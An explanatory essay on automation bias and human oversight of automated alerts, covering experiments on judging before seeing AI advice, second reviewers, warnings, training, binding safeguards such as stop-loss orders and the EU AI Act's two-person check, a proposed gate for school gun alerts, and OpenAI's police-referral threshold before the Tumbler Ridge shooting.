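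The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 1 request in 200 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.5%, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Better evidence of carelessness is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently able to reject what Claude proposes. But users often reject a plan just because they want something different, whereas they usually refuse a command because they have noticed a danger.

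By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. These are also advance commitments, but they commit the user not to check. Because the software carries them out, they don't fail because the user forgets, as a pledge to be careful can.

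Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble.

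Both trends could have more ordinary explanations. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have needed a while to find the setting they wanted. Users who approve every step also have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise once they stopped approving each one, even if experienced users watched no more closely than beginners.

Independent logs also suggest that users react more to results than to requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterwards is fine if the user can undo the damage, but too late if not. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible.

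### Why people ignore some alerts and obey others

A doctor who overrides 98% of alerts and a programmer who approves 97% of an agent's requests are both clicking the button that lets them get on with their work, even though the doctor seems to trust machines too little and the programmer too much. A pilot who lands from an unstable approach is doing much the same thing.

| Signal | Response that lets the work continue | How often people chose it |
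|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach | Land | About 97% |
| Medication alert | Override | 22% to 98%, depending on the hospital and alert |
| Agent's request for permission | Approve | 97% |
| TCAS instruction to climb or descend | Keep flying as before | 23% |

Convenience can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit the last row or the engine-fire experiment, in which nearly every pilot disrupted the flight by shutting down an engine. In both cases, the alert warns of a disaster within seconds or minutes, and pilots have practised the response.

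The accuracy of the alerts explains part of the remaining variation in compliance. Doctors overrode far more of the painkiller warnings when the patient's history gave them a reason to, and the officers in London began rejecting face matches after a run of false ones. But accuracy is a poor explanation of how pilots respond to TCAS. The system typically issues an instruction to level off when pilots are climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude where they would have levelled off anyway, so many of these instructions must seem unnecessary. Yet pilots follow them about twice as often as instructions to climb or descend.

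An explanation based on the effort of complying fits the TCAS figures better. A pilot who is about to level off can comply by doing so slightly early, and some pilots may have appeared to comply when they were only carrying out their original plan. Climbing away from an assigned altitude takes more effort. Going around (abandoning the landing) takes even more, since the crew must fly a rare and demanding maneuver and then repeat the landing.

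How close a person is to finishing also seems to matter. The pilots who landed from unstable approaches decided to do so at an average height of about 800 feet, little more than a minute from the runway. Claude Code users reject plans, which come before the work begins, 13 times as often as permission requests, which arrive during it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". None of these comparisons isolates the effect of interruption from other differences. A go-around, for instance, is costly as well as late.

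The evidence that blame matters is weak. Among pilots who had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around, 45% of those describing a landing said their company reprimanded pilots for such landings, compared with 50% of those describing a go-around. Chance could easily explain that difference. Hardly any said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, so fear of a reprimand should have encouraged them to follow the rule and go around. Those describing a landing reported slightly more pressure from colleagues, but even they rated it as weak. Blame may matter more when an overseer could be held responsible for ignoring a real gun, a much more public failure than a long landing. The records from cockpits, hospitals and coding agents don't show whether it does.

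A restraint rule is most at risk of being broken when acting on the alert finishes the job. A detective can close a case by accepting a face match, while looking for phone records prolongs it. A school safety officer who reviews alerts all day can finish each one by cancelling it, which gives the officer less reason to call the police on a weak alert but more reason to dismiss a real one. A principal who receives the same alert can't cancel it, but can get rid of the problem by telling a police officer.

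## Tests of safeguards that rely on human judgment

An institution can leave decisions with its overseers but change the conditions in which they make them. It can ask them to judge a case before seeing the alert, add a colleague, hold them accountable, warn them, train them or redesign the screen. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, but seldom on people under time pressure.

### Judging before seeing the alert

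Under a judgment-first procedure, the overseer studies the case and records a verdict before seeing the system's conclusion. The overseer can then compare the two and may still change the verdict.

Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it. They agree with the rating 96.8% of the time, although only about 18% of the software's predictions of reoffending come true.

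In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases, and a fictitious AI rated how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Its rating in the third case contradicted the witnesses. Among people who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66% reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. Most of this advantage disappeared when the first group saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it. At that point 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the people who had seen it from the start, a difference that chance could explain. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had the same outcome.

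Few people adopted the wrong rating outright (17% in the first experiment), but nearly half moved to "medium", which in an investigation might be enough to keep an innocent person under suspicion. The recorded first verdict may therefore be more useful to a supervisor than to the overseer. If a detective becomes more suspicious of someone after a face match and the file contains no other new evidence, the supervisor can see that the match caused the change.

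Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that answering before seeing AI advice still helped people after they saw it. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who answered first were right in the end 54% of the time, compared with 37% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other group. Perhaps having to choose a reason made them hold on to their answer more firmly than Agudo's participants did, but neither experiment tested that.

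Experts can also hold too firmly to their own first judgments. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Those who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, while those who made their own diagnosis first reported 65%. After seeing the flags, the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

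The value of judging first therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. On the findings with the most certain answers, the radiologists who judged first were 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. If w is the share of cases in which the system is wrong, judging first improves accuracy when

4 × w > 2 × (1 − w)

that is, when the system is wrong more than a third of the time. In Yan's experiment, the gain was 16 points and the loss 1 point, so the break-even error rate is only about 6%. Both figures are rough, especially the radiologists', but most alerts about rare threats are false, which puts them well above either threshold.

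When the AI is very good, seeing its opinion first can work better than answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 to help them diagnose written cases. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% overall, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, but this difference was not reliable. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group.

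The doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the system with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. Similarly, if a detective tells a system whom they suspect before asking for its opinion, the system may repeat that suspicion, which would look like corroboration.

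### Making people stop and think

Judging first is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people who might otherwise accept an answer automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three designs, others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

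When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% right. Across all questions, people with AI did better than people without it, and the forcing designs did not change their accuracy.

The three designs did about equally well. A compulsory pause might therefore help as much as a recorded judgment, although the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Overseers who dislike a safeguard may look for ways around it, as many users of coding agents have done with permission requests.

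Forcing designs may also work better for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that these people followed wrong suggestions 77% of the time without a forcing design and 57% with one. The rate for other people fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could have been chance. The share of right answers rose by similar amounts in both groups (21 and 17 points), so whether the groups differ depends on the measure.

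Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. The task is among the closest in these experiments to judging whether somebody is dangerous.

### When the alert comes first

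All these procedures depend on the overseer having a case to judge before the system produces its result. A radiologist has one because the X-ray is already on the list. But a school safety officer usually looks at the camera outside the gym only after the detector reports a gun there, and so already knows its result. A detective checking a face match has the same problem, because the software supplies the suspect.

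Part of the procedure can still work. Before running a search, the detective can write down the culprit's apparent age, height and tattoos from the video, and what evidence would rule a suspect out, so that the match can't influence these notes.

For a gun detector, the system could send reviewers unlabelled pictures and ask what the person is holding. Some would come from alerts and the rest from ordinary moments, so receiving a picture would not reveal that the detector had raised an alert. The reviewer would see the alert only after answering. This would take extra seconds and many extra pictures, and a reviewer who sees almost nothing but phones and umbrellas may grow careless. None of the experiments above tested such a scheme.

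### A second person

Adding a colleague did not make people better at catching the automation's errors in simulated flights. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives from the automation and to miss events that it failed to announce.

People may check less carefully when they know that someone or something else has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. When the robot started missing defects, the people working with it found an average of 3.3, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about as much of each board, so an institution can't assume that a reviewer who opens every picture is examining it properly.

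In a blind second check, the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. As in the London example, two independent reviewers who each wrongly accept 20% of false alerts, and must both accept before anyone acts, wrongly act on 4% of them. If the second reviewer instead sees the first verdict and simply adopts it half the time, the rate becomes

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

or 12%, three times as high. The file would show two approvals either way.

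The experiments on judging first are indirect evidence for blind checks, because they show what happens when people see another verdict before forming their own. That verdict came from an AI, but Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and civilians changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI.

A blind check is also easier to arrange than judging before the alert, because only the first reviewer has to know about the alert. The second reviewer can receive the two photographs without the similarity score or the first reviewer's opinion. Blinding removes the influence of the first opinion, but both reviewers still rely on the same photographs.

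### Accountability and warnings

Telling people that they will have to answer for a decision might make them check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in flight simulations in 2000. According to a summary in *Check the box!*, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias. A school that judges its safety staff on how quickly they respond shouldn't expect the same benefit.

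Professional pilots responded differently. In the experiment with the false engine fire, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and some pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they had checked carefully. The pattern fits the earlier evidence that people act more reliably on intentions that rest on their own beliefs, but it doesn't show how an institution could make people feel accountable.

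*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning that the system could make errors. Ninety-three people used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The reminder made people feel more responsible, but they checked no more than a control group. Those warned about errors checked more, opening an average of 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with 8 in the control group.

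The extra checking did not lead to reliably better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. But the people who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. An institution that surveys its staff after a warning could easily mistake that confidence for better judgment.

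*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which people sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells. On the images that the AI got wrong, the error rate was 32% for people who had been warned, 35% for people who had not, and 4% for people working without AI. The warning seemed to help more afterwards, when everyone worked without AI. The error rate on images of this kind was then 15% for the warned group and 24% for the unwarned group, so the warned group had apparently picked up less of the AI's mistake.

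Knowing that a system makes mistakes may not help much in an emergency. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigations found that the operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

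### Training with staged failures

Training can let people experience a system's failures rather than just warn them that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than those who had only seen it work, but they still didn't check everything.

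Training people about automation bias may also reduce the errors that restraint rules are meant to prevent. In the crew experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training on the bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This was a better result than in the gauge experiment, where students who were only told to verify every directive still followed over half of the wrong ones. Omission errors probably persisted because nothing happens at the moment of an omission to remind people of their training.

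The police in London began to reject face matches only after the system had been wrong repeatedly. Staged failures could provide that experience without anyone being stopped in the street. A school could send its reviewers a false gun alert every few weeks, record whether they opened the live camera, and then immediately tell them the alert was false.

If staff learn that most alerts are drills, they may treat a real one as a drill. A staged alert must also go no further than the reviewer. At Kenwood, fifteen people received the alert, and any of them could have passed a staged one to the police.

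### Changing what the screen shows

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found more automation bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how an AI's verdict changes the amount of evidence people demand. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received verdicts from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore evidence and uncertainty on the screen but saw no verdict.

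The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accept, and F is the share of false ones they accept. Z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling real themes from false ones, and a higher c means they demand more evidence before accepting a theme.

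Without AI, the response criterion (c) was about 1.16, which is cautious. An AI verdict alone lowered c by 0.19, and a verdict with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy did not reliably change, so an institution that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift.

If d′ is 1, lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes that people accept from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%. That might be worthwhile when a miss is worse than a false alarm. In arrest decisions, the same drop would nearly double the share of innocent people whom the overseer accepts as matches.

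People who saw no verdict kept a threshold close to that of people without AI. It was 0.09 lower, compared with 0.19 lower for people who saw only a verdict, but both the 0.09 drop and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People who saw no verdict also took longer to decide, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a verdict. A detective can spare the extra twenty seconds, but someone responding to a gun alert may not be able to. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but a verdict lowered their threshold just as much.

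#### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad AI recommendations. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. About half saw which features had led to the AI's answer, and these explanations made the AI seem more transparent.

Seeing the AI as transparent was directly associated with less wrong reliance, which means abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one (−0.26). But people who saw the AI as transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes were associated with more wrong reliance (+0.43). The net association was with more wrong reliance (+0.17).

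This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. People who had followed the AI may have reported more trust in it to justify having done so. Even if every link is causal, the effect of the explanations themselves is small, at about 0.03 (0.19 × 0.17).

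Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. A box drawn around the supposed gun meets that condition, unlike a paragraph about the software's confidence, because it shows the reviewer at once what the software reacted to.

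Disagreeing should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many real screens make disagreeing harder than agreeing. With RisCanvi, for example, an official can agree by clicking one button but has to do more to disagree.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

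The table ranks the remedies by how strong the experimental evidence is that they stop people from acting on wrong advice. The order is a judgment, and the evidence for the lower-ranked remedies differs little in strength.

| Remedy | Evidence | Tested under a deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Several randomised experiments, most but not all favorable | Yes, with a 60-second timer |
| Training on failures and bias | Fewer commission errors in one experiment, more checking in another | Simulators ran in real time, but nobody compared deadlines |
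| Evidence without a verdict | One experiment, with a stricter threshold but no gain in accuracy | No |
| Warnings about errors | More checking, little or no gain in accuracy | No |
| Accountability | Conflicting results | Simulators only, as for training |
| Explanations | Helpful only when they make checking easy | Yes, with mixed results |
| A second person who knows the first verdict | No benefit in crews | Simulators only, as for training |

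A blind second check is not ranked because the case for it rests on probability and on experiments with single reviewers. It would probably rank near the top if somebody tested it.

Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles to test judging first under time pressure. Participants who answered before seeing advice were less likely to follow it when it was bad. But they could continue after the timer ran out, and they saw the puzzle before any advice appeared. Someone who has ten seconds to respond to a gun alert has neither advantage.

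## Safeguards that block the forbidden action

None of the remedies tested so far prevents an overseer from acting on an alert alone. A binding safeguard does, until a set condition is met. If a police dispatch system blocks any gun alert that a reviewer hasn't approved, overseers can't break the rule, whether they have forgotten it or think that following it would be reckless.

### Automatic sales and reminders

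The clearest experimental comparison comes from trading, where investors tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Many plan to sell if their loss reaches a set level and then don't. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, tested whether making the plan binding helps.

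In one experiment, 72 students traded six fictitious assets over about 30 rounds. Each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%, with fixed odds that the students didn't know. An asset that had fallen a long way was probably a poor one, so there was little reason to keep it. One group bought and sold by hand. A second group set an upper and a lower price limit when buying an asset, and the computer sold it once its price reached either limit. A third group set the same kind of limits and saw a message when the price reached one, but had to sell the asset themselves.

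The 2016 working paper reports how often people sold when they could have, with 22 people per group:

| | By hand | Reminder | Automatic sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to sell at a loss that people took | 5.9% | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Chances to sell at a gain that people took | 14.1% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 25.2% is a share of chances to sell, not of losing assets eventually sold, because an asset held at a loss for ten rounds counts as ten chances. Still, the automatic orders quadrupled the rate, while the reminders did not raise it. Forgetting can't explain why the reminders failed, because they showed people their own plan at the moment it applied, and people didn't follow it.

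The evidence on reminders is weaker than the evidence on automatic orders. People were randomly assigned to trade by hand or to have automatic orders available, but the reminder group took part in a separate session. Seven of the 22 people who could use automatic orders never set a limit, yet they showed almost as little of the disposition effect as those who did. The orders can't have sold anything for these seven, so they may have had more self-control, or their result may be due to chance. The automatic orders also did not reliably raise earnings.

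The block was mild. Students could change their limits in any round and could buy an asset back at the same price right after the computer sold it, so the orders only changed what happened if the student did nothing. A block that takes some effort to override might therefore be enough for overseers too, although the brokerage customers whom Heimer and colleagues studied often moved their loss limits further away once they were losing real money.

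An overseer's restraint rule differs from an investor's stop-loss order in two ways. First, a computer can check whether a price has fallen below 90, but not whether a witness's evidence is independent of a face match. Second, a stop-loss order makes a sale that the investor is reluctant to make, whereas a restraint rule has to prevent an action that the overseer is eager to take. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that their orders could not help people who wanted to stop themselves from selling a winning asset too early. So the experiment supports automating a response rule, as Airbus did when it let the autopilot fly collision advisories, more directly than it supports blocking an arrest.

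The limits in the gambling experiment by Heimer and colleagues are closer to a restraint rule, because they marked the point at which people should stop. Most people who reached a non-binding limit kept gambling, which a binding limit made impossible.

A binding order also enforces a plan whether it is good or bad. Fischbacher and colleagues cite a study of Finnish investors in which those who used automatic orders to sell at a gain showed a stronger disposition effect than other investors.

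### Two people before anyone acts

A law can block an action by requiring someone to build a safeguard that prevents it. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features to come with measures ensuring that two people separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. The maker can build these measures into the system or leave them for the user to carry out. They would be a binding safeguard if software withheld the suspect's name until two people had confirmed the match, but not if they were only instructions in a manual.

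Identification here means comparing one person with a database of many. The Act's definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be. The article therefore covers a police search of a mug-shot gallery but not a gun detector, which doesn't identify anybody.

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum could remove the block from the uses in which a mistaken identification is most likely to lead to an arrest. But legislators have to decide in advance that two checks would be disproportionate, so an officer can't make that decision when an alert appears.

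The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year moved it to 2 December 2027. The European Commission wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on a fixed one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a face-search system in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it could apparently use it for more than two and a half years without the second check.

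The word "separately" requires less than it seems to. Under Recital 73 of the Act, the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. The recital does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict.

Even two people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake, since they are looking at the same photographs. As in the London example, two verifiers who each wrongly accept 20% of false matches both accept only 4% if their errors are independent. Now suppose that in a tenth of false matches the two faces are so alike that everyone accepts them, and that each verifier accepts a ninth of the rest. Each still accepts 20% overall, but the share that both accept rises to

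0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.11

or 11%. Face-recognition software selects for resemblance, so the second assumption is the more realistic one. By requiring independent evidence before a warrant, Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams asks for more than a second pair of eyes, but it depends on people following it.

### A gate for gun alerts

A school system could build its own block for gun alerts. One possible design has four rules:

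1. The alert goes to the trained reviewer on duty and to nobody else.
2. The reviewer opens the live camera, then releases or cancels the alert. Only a release creates a case number, and police dispatchers don't send officers to an automated alert without one.
3. Every message about the alert links to a single record and never contains a copy of the picture. When the reviewer cancels, the word "cancelled" replaces the picture on every screen, including the dispatcher's.
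4. If the reviewer hasn't opened the alert after 10 seconds, it passes to a backup reviewer, and after 20 seconds to a permanently staffed desk. After 30 seconds, the dispatcher receives it with the label "automated alert, not reviewed", opens the live camera and takes the reviewer's place.

The third rule exists because a cancellation sent as a separate message is easy to miss, as it was at Kenwood. The fourth prevents a reviewer's absence from deciding the outcome. If each of the three reviewers independently misses 5% of alerts, all three will miss the same alert 1 time in 8,000. In practice this would happen more often, because whatever keeps one reviewer from the screen, such as a fire drill, may keep the others away too.

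The block should cover only the action that does serious harm. Locking the outside doors does little harm if the alert is false, so the software can do it at once.

Requiring two reviewers to agree before a release, as the EU's rule does, can be more or less safe depending on how often alerts are right. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,089 alerts were true, and a reviewer confirmed 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. If a second, independent reviewer also had to confirm, the school would send police after about 47 fewer innocent people but would dismiss eight more real guns. Adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if missing a real gun is less than about six times as bad as a mistaken armed response, which hardly anybody would say it is.

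If only 1% of alerts are true, which is closer to Baltimore County's record, the same second reviewer prevents about 47 mistaken responses per 1,000 alerts and misses about one more real gun. The break-even ratio is then about 52. A second signature makes much more sense for a face match, because police who are wrongly refused usually lose a lead but can keep looking for other evidence.

Suppose a coach walks past the reviewer's desk, sees the picture on the screen and phones the police to report a boy with a gun outside the gym. The software can't block this call because the call doesn't go through it. Dispatchers can catch some of these calls by using a form that requires them to enter the source of the information before they can send a car. The options are a person who saw the gun, an automated alert, or unknown. If the coach mentions the detector, the dispatcher looks up the record and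 finds that the reviewer has cancelled the alert. If the coach says only "there's a boy with a gun", the dispatcher will probably enter a witness, and officers will set off believing that someone saw a weapon. A call straight to a police officer stationed at the school would bypass the form as well.

No sensible design would close the gap completely. The reviewer in this example wrongly cancels the alert for one real gun in ten, and the third rule then spreads that mistake to every screen at once. After that, only a phone call from someone who has seen the gun can bring the police.

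### The threshold before Tumbler Ridge

People can die even when everyone follows a rule. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

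OpenAI had considered alerting Canadian police about the school shooting suspect, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

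This threshold was a written policy that people applied, so it was not strictly a binding safeguard. But it was a restraint rule, and the company says people followed it. A technical block with the same condition would have produced the same result.

Outsiders can't check that account. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued the company in September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Other plaintiffs allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. If they are right, the threshold was not the real reason for the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not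 alerting the police (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

One terrible outcome doesn't prove that a threshold was wrong, since the same threshold also spared an unknown number of harmless people a visit from the police. The break-even reasoning used for gun alerts gives a rough test. If a mass shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral would prevent one planned shooting in ten, then referring a user is worthwhile when the chance that they are planning a shooting is above about 1 in 1,000. A reviewer could easily judge the chance to be higher than that without seeing any imminent plan. But that break-even chance rises if referrals do more harm than assumed, for example if officers arrive with guns drawn, or if people in distress stop confiding in a chatbot because it might report them.

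Requiring the risk to be imminent works poorly for this kind of alert. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the risk may not have been imminent in June. The reviewers judged the account once, on what it contained then, and the ban ended the conversation that might have shown more. O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. For slow threats, a rule should let reviewers return to a case later, so that they don't have to choose between dismissing it and calling the police.

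OpenAI has since loosened the rule. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer them, and O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag an account and trained staff review it in context. A few cases then get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and help from mental health experts. The company still notifies police only of an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers may now infer one from less evidence. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI made the changes voluntarily and can reverse them at any time.

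Flexible criteria can catch a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but they also leave more to the judgment of a reviewer who is reading an alarming conversation and knows what happened the last time colleagues held back. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but published no earlier figure for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Nobody outside the company can tell from that number how much difference the new criteria made, or how many of the referred users were dangerous.

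### Emergency exceptions

An institution that fears this kind of outcome may keep its rule but add "except in an emergency". For gun alerts, that exception would always apply, because every gun alert signals an emergency. The exception needs a condition that the alert can't meet by itself, such as the sound of shots or a caller who has seen the weapon. The 30-second limit in the school design is such a condition because it depends on whether anyone has answered rather than how frightening the picture is.

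Even a well-drafted exception can become routine without anybody deciding to abandon the rule. An overseer uses it for an alert that looks bad but turns out to be false, faces no consequences, and finds it easier to use again. No study measured this with AI alerts, but the compliance records show similar habits. Most pilots who landed from an unstable approach rated the landing as normal, and many Claude Code users gave standing permission for commands the software would otherwise have asked about.

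Requiring approval afterwards is one way to slow the drift. If police in the EU start a live face search in an emergency and the authority then refuses to authorize it, they must stop and delete the results. Later approval suits a search because police can undo much of it. An armed response may involve pointing a gun at a teenager, which nobody can undo, so it needs a check beforehand, even one that lasts only ten seconds.

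An institution can also detect overuse without judging each case. If about 1% of alerts are real and staff invoke the exception on 5% of all alerts, at least four in five of those uses were for false alerts. Someone other than the person who used the exception should review each use within a day or so. If the same good reason keeps coming up, such as having no backup reviewer at the desk on Friday evenings, the institution should fix the rota or rewrite the rule.
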